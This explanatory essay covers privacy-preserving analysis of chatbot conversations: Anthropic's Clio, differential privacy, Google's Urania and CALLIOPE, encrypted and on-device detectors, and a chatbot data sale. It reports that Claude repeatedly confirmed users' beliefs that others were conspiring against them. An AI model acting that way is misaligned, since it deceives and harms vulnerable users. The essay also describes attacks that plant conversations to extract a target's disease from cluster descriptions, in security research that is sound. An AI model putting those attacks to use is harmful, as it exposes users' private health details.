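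A larger model then compares 50 summaries from the group with 50 similar ones from outside it, and gives the group a name that describes what sets it apart, such as "Ask about taking other people's ADHD medication to study". Finally, a model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where this one might sit under "Ask about misusing medicines", which sits under "Get health advice". An analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

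The analyst would see the group's label, size and two-sentence description, but nothing about Tom, Leeds or Dr Hale. The analyst would learn that students are taking each other's medication, which a self-harm detector would not be designed to find, but could not help the student whose heart was racing.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with this method costs about $49, so a provider can cover far more conversations than it could pay people to read.

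### The privacy layers

The instruction to omit identifying details is the first layer of protection, and the model that names the groups receives a similar instruction. Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person might have fifty conversations about the same rare illness.

In the last layer, an automated audit, a model rates each group's label and description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains no identifying detail). A rating of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes groups that score below 3.

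One example in the auditor's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and scores 5. Another mentions a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town and scores 2. These ratings are reasonable because the audit measures whether a description could identify someone, not how sensitive it is.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers by running the auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. None of the group descriptions scored 3 or below. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, the auditor was right 98% of the time.

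The weakness of the first test is that the auditor was part of the system it was checking. If the auditor fails to recognise some kind of private information, it will let that information through and also report that none is left.

### Does it sort conversations correctly?

Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on 19,476 conversations they had generated in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the correct subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, which is more relevant to oversight because it covered 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to the model's tendency to avoid writing or describing harmful material.

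Staff had to read some real conversations to check the summaries. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left some subjects out. In those cases the model usually kept the more harmful request.

That tendency would help with a conversation like Joel's, since his wish to die would probably take priority over his chemistry grade in the summary. But Clio puts each conversation in only one group, so his friend Sam's drinking would not count towards any group about alcohol. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

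### What Clio has found

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to expect. It ran Clio on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, after releasing that ability in October 2024, and on political conversations before that year's American elections. Many groups of political conversations were harmless, such as those in which people asked how the system of government works. Others led to closer review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules prohibit.

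The third use is finding mistakes in existing detectors. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's detectors flagged them with a language model's rating of how concerning they were. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the detectors wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

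The same comparison could improve alerts to parents. It might show that a self-harm detector keeps flagging song lyrics or misses teenagers who write in a particular slang. It can't fully replace clinicians reading a sample of unflagged conversations, because the language model could misunderstand the same slang. But clinicians could use it to decide where to start, and so read fewer harmless conversations.

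### From a group back to an account

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the audit, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". In the research version, employees have no access to the conversations.

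According to Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), its Trust and Safety team looks for groups whose labels suggest a breach of the rules, such as one about misleading fundraising emails for a campaign. The team can then identify accounts in the group, review them and take action. Anthropic restricts this work to a small number of staff and does not penalise accounts automatically based on Clio's results.

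Aggregation protects users only while the provider keeps the groups separate from the accounts. The software has to process conversations individually before it can group them, so the provider chooses whether to keep the link to each user and who may see it. Anthropic describes tracing groups back to accounts as a way to catch people who break its rules. A provider could do the same to find everyone in a group about suicidal thoughts, and would then be back to reading conversations and deciding whom to alert.

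The research version can also prompt enforcement. According to Anthropic (2026), when a research project finds violations, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. Nobody is identified in those results, but the team learns from them what to look for.

### What later studies learned about harm

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and used Clio to study the 131,484 (2.9%) in which adults sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Claude resisted something the user wanted or said in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, often over dangerous dieting or self-harm. Users' language became slightly more positive by the end of the conversations.

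Anthropic found it reassuring that conversations did not clearly become more negative. But, as it acknowledges in a footnote, people tend to describe a problem first and discuss what to do about it later, which could make the ending sound more positive even if Claude had not helped. Anthropic also did not follow individual users over time, so a person who came back every night for a month would look much like thirty people who each came once, and the study can't show whether anyone was becoming dependent on Claude.

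For its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. According to Harvard's summary, the study covered about 1.1 million conversations, with identifying details removed before classification. OpenAI says its researchers did not read users' messages. United Nations University says they worked in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

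Fixed categories are less likely to expose a secret than descriptions a model writes freely, but they can't reveal a danger that nobody listed. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the main split as 49% asking for information or advice, 40% asking ChatGPT to do something, and 11% "expressing". That last category could include both a complaint about the weather and a message like Joel's. These figures help show what people do with ChatGPT, but they provide almost no information about harm.

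*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches to study how often conversations with Claude might weaken people's autonomy by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or taking over personal decisions. A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on fixed scales from "none" to "severe". Clio's grouping method then produced descriptions of the worst cases.

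About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe risks to autonomy appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

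The study also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken their autonomy. Complaints would probably never have revealed this, because someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them, for example, may be very pleased with a chatbot that agrees.

The counts are less certain than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that counts "moderate" as close enough to "severe". Because the rate is so low, most of the conversations counted could also be harmless ones that the model rated wrongly, as with OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning.

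### When nobody can check the conversations

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's users with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of the conversations. This strengthens independent oversight, because outsiders had previously depended mostly on the companies' own analyses or on public collections of chats.

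Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading groups, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused the model to produce misleading descriptions.

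Anthropic also warns in the appendix that the descriptions tend to overstate harm. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even where there wasn't one. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". The prompts also encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which adds to the overstatement. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to count harms with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and to use the groups only to understand what those harms look like.

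A regulator or journalist who saw a large group labelled "uncritical sycophancy" could easily draw the wrong conclusion and would have no way to check it. Joel's mother has the same problem with an alert that gives only a type of concern, but here it could affect a judgement about millions of people.

### Can the descriptions give people away?

Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and test the result. These tests can miss attacks and mistakes the testers did not think of.

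Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested a cruder design that groups conversations and describes each group by quoting examples. He planted fake email addresses and other recognisable text in 3,000 invented conversations, and the descriptions exposed planted text in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. When he withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like contact details, no planted text leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. His deletion rules also covered the patterns of the planted text, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch details in an unexpected form. The main lesson is not to quote users, and Clio's models write their own descriptions instead.

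In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio to test its design against an attacker. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. To try to learn the target's disease, the attacker added specially written chats to the collection and studied the group descriptions.

With Claude models running the system, the attacker got a confident answer for 17 of 100 targets, and all 17 were correct. With Qwen models, the attacker got 65 confident answers, and 64 were correct. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone succeeded 22% of the time.

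The attack became much harder as the collection grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version exposed 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Every answer was still correct, so a few people remained completely exposed even when most were safe.

Across four families of models, 163 group descriptions gave away a target's disease, and the auditor flagged none of them. More than half got the top score for privacy, partly because they contained no names. But an attacker who already knows that a colleague is 47 and has trouble breathing can learn his disease from a description that doesn't name him.

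Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, randomly samples conversations from a very large pool, and has staff check each description before sharing it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance, and that some malicious groups already automate huge numbers of conversations.

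Anthropic is probably right about the size of the risk to an ordinary user. If it sampled one conversation in 100 and the attack worked on 2% of sampled chats, the overall chance of success against a given target's chat would be one in 5,000. But the attack shows that the auditor's 98% accuracy on Anthropic's own examples was a poor guide to how it would perform against someone trying to fool it. Urania, a similar system with a formal privacy guarantee, resisted the attack better but produced less useful descriptions.

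For an outside audit, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results it planned to publish, but did not let them plant conversations. They identified no users, though they linked one group to a popular open-source software project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic planned to raise the minimum group size substantially.

### Dangers too rare to form a group

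A higher minimum group size protects people better but hides more rare dangers. Suppose a provider analyses a million conversations and requires at least 50 in each group. A danger that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would turn up about ten times, which is too few. Anthropic merges some small groups into larger ones, so those ten conversations might be included under a broader label, where nobody would notice them. If the provider analysed ten million conversations, the danger would turn up about 100 times, but raising the minimum to 500 would hide it again.

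Leaving a small group out of published results doesn't always keep it secret. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If the results show 70% "low" and 29% "medium", anyone can work out that the one remaining conversation was "high". This is harmless for frustration, but it could matter if the missing category were suicidal intent and the 100 conversations came from one small town.

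Anthropic switches off the minimum group size for enforcement, which lets staff see small groups but removes the protection that made the system private. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. One user planning an attack, like the one in Tumbler Ridge, would not form a pattern.

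## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Anthropic can test Clio's protections only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a mathematical limit on privacy loss that holds whatever an attacker knows or tries. It requires the provider to add random noise to everything it publishes, which makes the results less accurate.

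Suppose a provider publishes a report on a million users, including Joel. If the provider would have been almost as likely to publish the same report without his data, nobody can learn much about him from reading it. This requires adding random noise, because an exact count would be one higher with Joel in it, and anyone who knew about all the other users could work out whether he was included.

### The definition

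A method M is differentially private if it meets this condition:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

D is a collection of data, and D′ is the same collection with one person's data missing or changed. M(D) is the noisy result the method produces from D. S is any set of possible results, such as all reports of a count above 240, and P is the probability that the result is in S. The condition must hold for every S and every such pair of collections, in either order.

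The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), Kearns, Roth and colleagues call e^ε the "risk multiplier", because it limits how much more likely any bad outcome becomes when a person's data is used. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Joel's classmates will decide he is suicidal after reading a report that leaves him out. If the report includes him, ε = 0.1 keeps that chance below about 1.1%, and ε = 1 keeps it below about 2.7%. Setting ε = 5 rules out almost nothing, since e^5 is about 148.

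The number δ (delta) allows for rare results that break this limit. When δ = 0, the limit has no exceptions. Otherwise δ has to be tiny, because a provider that picked one of its million users at random and published everything they had written would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. If a report shows that most teenagers who use a chatbot after midnight say they are lonely, Joel's mother may conclude that he is lonely too. She could have concluded the same if the provider had left his conversations out of the data, so the report does not break the guarantee.

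As in private training, it matters whether the guarantee covers everything Joel wrote or only one conversation. If it covers one conversation, D and D′ differ only in that conversation. If he wrote on 40 nights and the system protects each conversation at ε = 0.1, the limit for all 40 together is ε = 4, a risk multiplier of about 55. People in lasting distress may return often, so protection can be weakest for those with the most sensitive information.

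### A count from one school district

Suppose a district publishes how many of its 20,000 students had at least one flagged conversation during the year, and the true number is 240. A student with forty flagged conversations still adds only one to the count, so a little noise is enough to hide any one student.

*TEE-Graph* describes the usual method, which draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The distribution peaks sharply at zero, so small errors are the most likely. Its scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε. If one person can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of the noise is √2 ÷ ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1.

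At ε = 0.1, the published figure would fall within 30 of the truth 95% of the time, so the district would usually report between 210 and 270 students. That is accurate enough to decide how many counsellors to hire. But in a class of 25 with one flagged student, the same noise could easily produce −12 or 19. Even at ε = 1, the figure would typically fall between −2 and 4, so the teacher could not tell whether one student had been flagged or none.

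Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about whether a particular student was flagged. Suppose Joel's classmates know that nobody else in the class was flagged and think there is a 50% chance that he was. A report with ε = 1 can raise their estimate to at most 73%, and one with ε = 0.1 can raise it to at most about 52%.

Each new report weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Forty weekly reports at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 4. If the same students were counted every week, someone could average the reports and reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 2. To keep the year's total at ε = 1, the district would have to give each weekly report ε = 0.025, which raises the standard deviation of its noise to 57. A single annual report could use ε = 1, with a standard deviation of only 1.4.

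Breaking the count down by school uses no extra ε, since each student attends only one school. However, the same noise has a larger relative effect on smaller counts. Adding a second table by age uses more ε, because every student then appears in both tables.

Exact figures fall outside the guarantee. *Differential privacy in the 2020 US census* describes a 2018 trial in which the Census Bureau added noise to most counts but left some exact, including each state's total. If a district of 20,000 students published its exact total, anyone who knew about all but one of the students could work out the last one. Few people know that much about a district, but someone is more likely to know it about a class.

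There is no agreed safe value of ε. For comparison, *Anonymization* reports that Microsoft used ε = 0.2 per user for estimates of broadband coverage in about 32,000 American zip codes. Data on broadband coverage is much less sensitive than conversations about suicide.

### Summaries written from keywords alone

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google's researchers built to find unexpected patterns, as Clio does, but with differential privacy.

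Urania summarises conversations and converts the summaries into numbers, as Clio does. But it groups them with a private version of k-means, which adds noise so that no single conversation can move a group's centre much. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes these assignments. It also adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size is too small.

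Next, a language model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and chooses up to five keywords for each summary from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Finally, a language model writes a title and a short description of the group from those keywords alone.

For the students taking each other's ADHD medication, the keywords might be "medication", "exams" and "sleep". The model that wrote the description would never receive Dr Hale's name, so it could not repeat the name. The name could only reach the description as a keyword, and the developers take the keyword list either from public chats or from words that still appear in enough private conversations after noise is added to the counts.

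Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that anything computed from a differentially private result stays private, so the whole process is protected however well the last model follows instructions. Clio, by contrast, relies on its models to leave out identifying details, and a user might trick them into including some. Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on any single user's influence, but the guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove covers only a single conversation.

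### What Urania lost

Clio's code was not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version to compare with Urania and ran both on a public collection of chats. They measured the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics also found |
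|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics. Between the first row and the last, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, because the private grouping produced fewer usable centres and put many of them far from any real conversation.

Liu and colleagues call the last row "high privacy", but its risk multiplier is 148. The multiplier in the first row is about 24 million, so Urania found most of the topics only at a setting where the formal guarantee offered almost no protection.

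A language model that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that common keywords make Urania's summaries more focused. The preference is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their summaries separately. In one example, where a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support. Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", a label that would not help an analyst looking for an unfamiliar danger.

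The researchers also tested for leaks. They invented 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and included that one in half of 200 runs. They then used a simple attack to infer from the summaries whether it had been included. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, although Knop and Liu conclude that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection". The test also used ε = 21, which allows risk to multiply by more than a billion, so the formal guarantee can't explain why the attack failed. Urania also resisted an attack by Annamalai and colleagues better than Clio did. That result is more persuasive because they designed the attack to extract a particular person's disease.

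### More conversations, less noise

Google has since used Urania with a far stronger guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0. Including any one conversation could therefore make a given result at most about 4% more likely.

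Group size is part of the explanation, since noise that would obscure a group of 50 conversations has little effect on a group of 5,000. Random sampling also helps, because an attacker can't be sure that a given conversation was in the study. For example, if a provider samples one conversation in 100, an analysis with ε = 1.6 on the sample gives every conversation in the full collection a guarantee of about ε = 0.04.

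This guarantee, too, covers a single conversation. For someone who had 50 conversations, the combined limit would be ε = 2, a risk multiplier of about 7. Like Anthropic's study of supportive conversations, this study could not track anyone across conversations.

The researchers also could not check the labels by reading conversations, and they treat the results as a rough guide to which uses are more common. That is good enough for studying football jerseys and restaurant menus, but not for telling a regulator whether self-harm has become more common.

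Two other Google systems are designed to lose less detail. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on Urania, found that Urania's quality falls rapidly when ε is small. CALLIOPE omits Urania's numerical grouping. It counts keywords across the whole collection, adds noise to the counts, and has a language model propose topics from the most common keywords. A model then assigns each conversation to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic to find narrower ones. Human raters comparing the two systems' results side by side tended to prefer CALLIOPE's. On a collection of about a million short texts, CALLIOPE cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

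When ε is very small, few keywords survive, and CALLIOPE relies more on the language model's existing predictions of what people talk about. The topics remain coherent, but a regulator should be wary of this, because a new danger that the model would not predict could be missing from the list. Cohen and colleagues also do not yet have a good way to keep updating the topics as new conversations arrive without using up the privacy allowance.

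*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer and publishes a table of artificial records whose overall statistics resemble those of the real conversations. An analyst could use the table to estimate how often the chatbot offered a helpline in conversations about self-harm, which separate lists of topics can't show. In the paper's tests, SHIP's output gave correct answers to 53–72% of factual questions, compared with 3–23% for Urania's. SHIP was designed for such questions and Urania for open-ended exploration, so the comparison favours SHIP.

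### Why it can't cover an alert

Chen and colleagues left out questions about individual records because these are "inherently less compatible with privacy". Alerting Joel's mother means answering such a question, and the definition of differential privacy shows how poorly such questions fit with privacy.

Suppose that in D Joel tells the chatbot he wants to die, and that D′ is identical except that he asks about chemistry. Let p1 be the probability that his mother gets an alert in the first case and p0 the probability in the second. A good system has a high p1 and a p0 close to zero. With δ = 0, the definition requires that:

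p1 ≤ e^ε × p0, so p0 ≥ p1 ÷ e^ε

The same rule applies to the event that she gets no alert, this time with the two collections swapped:

1 − p0 ≤ e^ε × (1 − p1), so p0 ≥ 1 − e^ε × (1 − p1)

The false-alarm rate p0 must be at least the larger of these two values. If the system catches 90% of dangerous conversations and ε = 1, the values are 33% and 73%, so the system would have to send alerts about at least 73% of harmless conversations.

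The last column below takes OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning as the base rate and treats each user as one case.

| ε | Risk multiplier | Lowest possible false-alarm rate | Highest possible share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.03% | 82% |

At ε = 5 the false-alarm rate looks tolerable, but danger is so rare that more than four in five alerts would still be wrong. Raising ε to 8 could make most alerts correct, but only by making the guarantee too weak to protect Joel.

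Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because a useful alert has to make Joel's mother much more certain that he is in danger, and ε limits how much any result can increase her certainty. Relaxing δ does not help either, because bringing the false-alarm rate at ε = 1 down to 1% would require a δ of at least 0.87, and a reasonable value is below one in a million.

A provider can still use differential privacy to train the detector and to add noise to its published count of alerts. Joel's mother would learn that he may be in danger, while someone reading the count could not tell that he was in it. The alert itself needs other safeguards, such as a high threshold and a limit on what it contains.

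### Privacy for everyone except the people sought

Kearns and colleagues proposed a version of differential privacy that allows searches that must identify individuals. They divide the population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection, and a protected group containing everyone else. D and D′ may differ only in the data of a protected person. The search can name targeted people, but its results must reveal very little about anyone else.

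The private data in the model is who is in contact with whom. The searcher can see the whole network but has to investigate people one at a time to find out who belongs to the targeted group. Investigations take a lot of resources, so the searcher uses the network to decide whom to investigate next.

Naming only guilty people can still expose an innocent one. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* describes a hypothetical person with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to a small-town doctor and to an uncle who specialises in the disease. If both men are arrested for fraud involving the disease, the neighbours may guess that the patient was the link that led investigators from one to the other.

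The algorithm starts with one known target and investigates that person's contacts, beginning with those who have the closest ties to known targets. Whenever it confirms another target, it investigates that person's contacts too, until it has found every target in the connected group. This stage needs no noise because the search always finds the same connected targets in the end, whoever the protected people know.

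To find a separate group of targets, the algorithm has to follow links through protected people, such as the patient in the example. It scores everyone not yet investigated by how close they are to the known targets, adds noise to the scores, and investigates people in order of their noisy scores. When it reaches a new target, an observer can't be confident that any one person's contacts led there. Each jump to a new group adds ε to the privacy loss, so the total for finding k groups is (k − 1) × ε, however many people the algorithm investigates.

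Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors linked by the films they had made together, with simulated targets. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary one, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. The gap was wider when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When they were scattered among many small groups, both searches found few of them. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout.

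### Who counts as a target?

Kearns and colleagues assume that people have already been divided into targeted and protected groups. They leave it to "law, policy, or choice" to decide who has a right to privacy, and the algorithm would work just as well for a government that put protesters in the targeted group. Its use can be legitimate only if a law or court limits whom the searcher may look for.

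They also assume that an investigation always gives the right answer and that nobody else notices it. A blood test on a sample already taken might come close to meeting both assumptions, but a reviewer reading a chat does not. In the earlier example of a million users, reviewers passed on about 499 false alerts, all of them about people the guarantee was meant to protect. A police visit is also hard to hide from the neighbours, even if the officers find nothing.

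In Kearns and colleagues' model, each person's status is fixed and separate from their private data, as an infection is separate from a list of contacts. A chatbot company, however, judges whether Joel is at risk from the very conversation it is supposed to protect. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible when the private data itself determines who is targeted. Their method would be better suited to tracing a network of accounts that plan violence together than to finding suicidal teenagers.

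Even if the company could correctly identify everyone at risk, Joel would be in the targeted group and would lose the guarantee altogether. That may be acceptable for a terrorist, but Joel has done nothing wrong and has good reason to keep his boyfriend secret. The minimum necessary rule would protect him better, since it limits what the alert can include about him even when the alert is justified.

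The guarantee also covers only what the results reveal, not what investigators see along the way. Kearns and colleagues point out that a searcher who investigated everyone and named only the real targets would achieve perfect protection (ε = 0), because the search would not depend on anyone's contacts. By the same standard, a company's staff could read every conversation, as long as they made no mistakes and sent alerts only about people in danger. Kearns and colleagues call such investigations an intrusion and acknowledge that their algorithm can require more of them to reveal less in its results.

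## Can the conversation be hidden from the company too?

Differential privacy limits what a company reveals when it publishes something. It doesn't protect the copy of Joel's conversation on the company's servers, which staff can read and others may one day obtain.

### Stolen, subpoenaed or sold

A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In 2020, patients began to receive emailed threats to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. A chatbot company may hold equally intimate records about far more people.

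Courts can also reach stored chats, as the ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs showed, and a company's promise to delete them may not prevent this. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times and others. The order lasted more than four months.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how chats can be sold. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". On 16 November 2026, the company filed a contract to sell its app, models and users' chats for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered three days earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale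 hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the contract, which requires a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer makes none about what it will do afterwards.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats came with users' profiles, their IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, including scores that may have helped protect people in distress.

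Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bid, Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running. It also says the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, though a teenager who signed up with a false age could still be counted as an adult. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The sale still needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

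A company can reduce all these risks by storing less data. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Google stores temporary chats for up to three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies can still read them during that time.

### Three places to hide a detector

A chatbot conversation is harder to hide than a message between two people. WhatsApp can carry Joel's message to Sam without reading it, but a chatbot has to process Joel's words to answer them. A private detector achieves little if the chatbot runs on an ordinary server, where the company can read the conversation. Both have to process the conversation without exposing it to the company, which they could do on the user's device, in sealed hardware, or by computing on text that stays encrypted throughout.

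Apple's Communication Safety is a detector of the first kind. It checks photos and videos on a child's own device, blurs any that contain nudity, warns the child and suggests ways to get help. Apple doesn't learn of the detection, and the feature doesn't alert the parents either. Apple's first design would have alerted parents of children under 13 if the child viewed or sent the picture anyway. Apple dropped the alert before releasing the feature in 2021, after critics warned that it could endanger children with hostile parents.

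A similar detector on Joel's phone could alert his mother without anyone at the company reading his words. It would have to be small enough to run on a phone, and Joel could avoid it by using another device. Anyone who owned the phone could also study the detector and learn which phrases it misses.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, and the machine's operator cannot read the data inside it. When the environment starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer, a process called attestation. Joel's phone can compare the fingerprint with a public list and, only if it finds a match, send his message encrypted so that only the sealed software can open it.

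Joel then has to trust the chip and whoever checks the software. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD environments using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen key, an attacker could make an ordinary server pass for a sealed one. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the company could carry it out far more easily than a thief could.

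The third method, homomorphic encryption, lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, Joel's phone needs the sum of 3 and 5. It adds a secret 40 to the 3 and a secret 60 to the 5, then sends 43 and 65. The server returns their sum, 108, and the phone subtracts 100 to get 8. Real schemes use much harder mathematics and can multiply as well as add, which is enough to run a neural network.

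Computing on encrypted text is very slow. In 2024 Jungho Moon and colleagues presented THOR, a system that ran BERT-base, a small language model often used for classification, on encrypted text. Processing 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Without encryption, it takes a few thousandths of a second. At THOR's speed, checking a million short messages a day would require about 7,000 graphics processors running constantly. Researchers are reducing the time, and detection should become practical before encrypted chat does, because a detector produces one score while a chatbot must write a whole reply.

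The score is also encrypted, and only Joel's phone can decrypt it. So the company wouldn't know it had flagged him, and his phone would have to send the alert.

| Method | What the company can learn | Main cost | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on the device | Nothing, if the chatbot runs there too | Limited to small models; easy to avoid or study | The device's maker and its software updates |
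| Detector in sealed hardware | Whatever the approved software sends out | Special servers and continual outside checks | The chip, its physical security and the people who check the code |
| Detector on encrypted text | The length and timing of messages | Minutes of computing for a short message | The encryption and the app that applies it |

### Google's provably private insights

Google has used the second method to study how people use Recorder without collecting their words. Recorder is an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the method, which uses some transcripts from people who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone".

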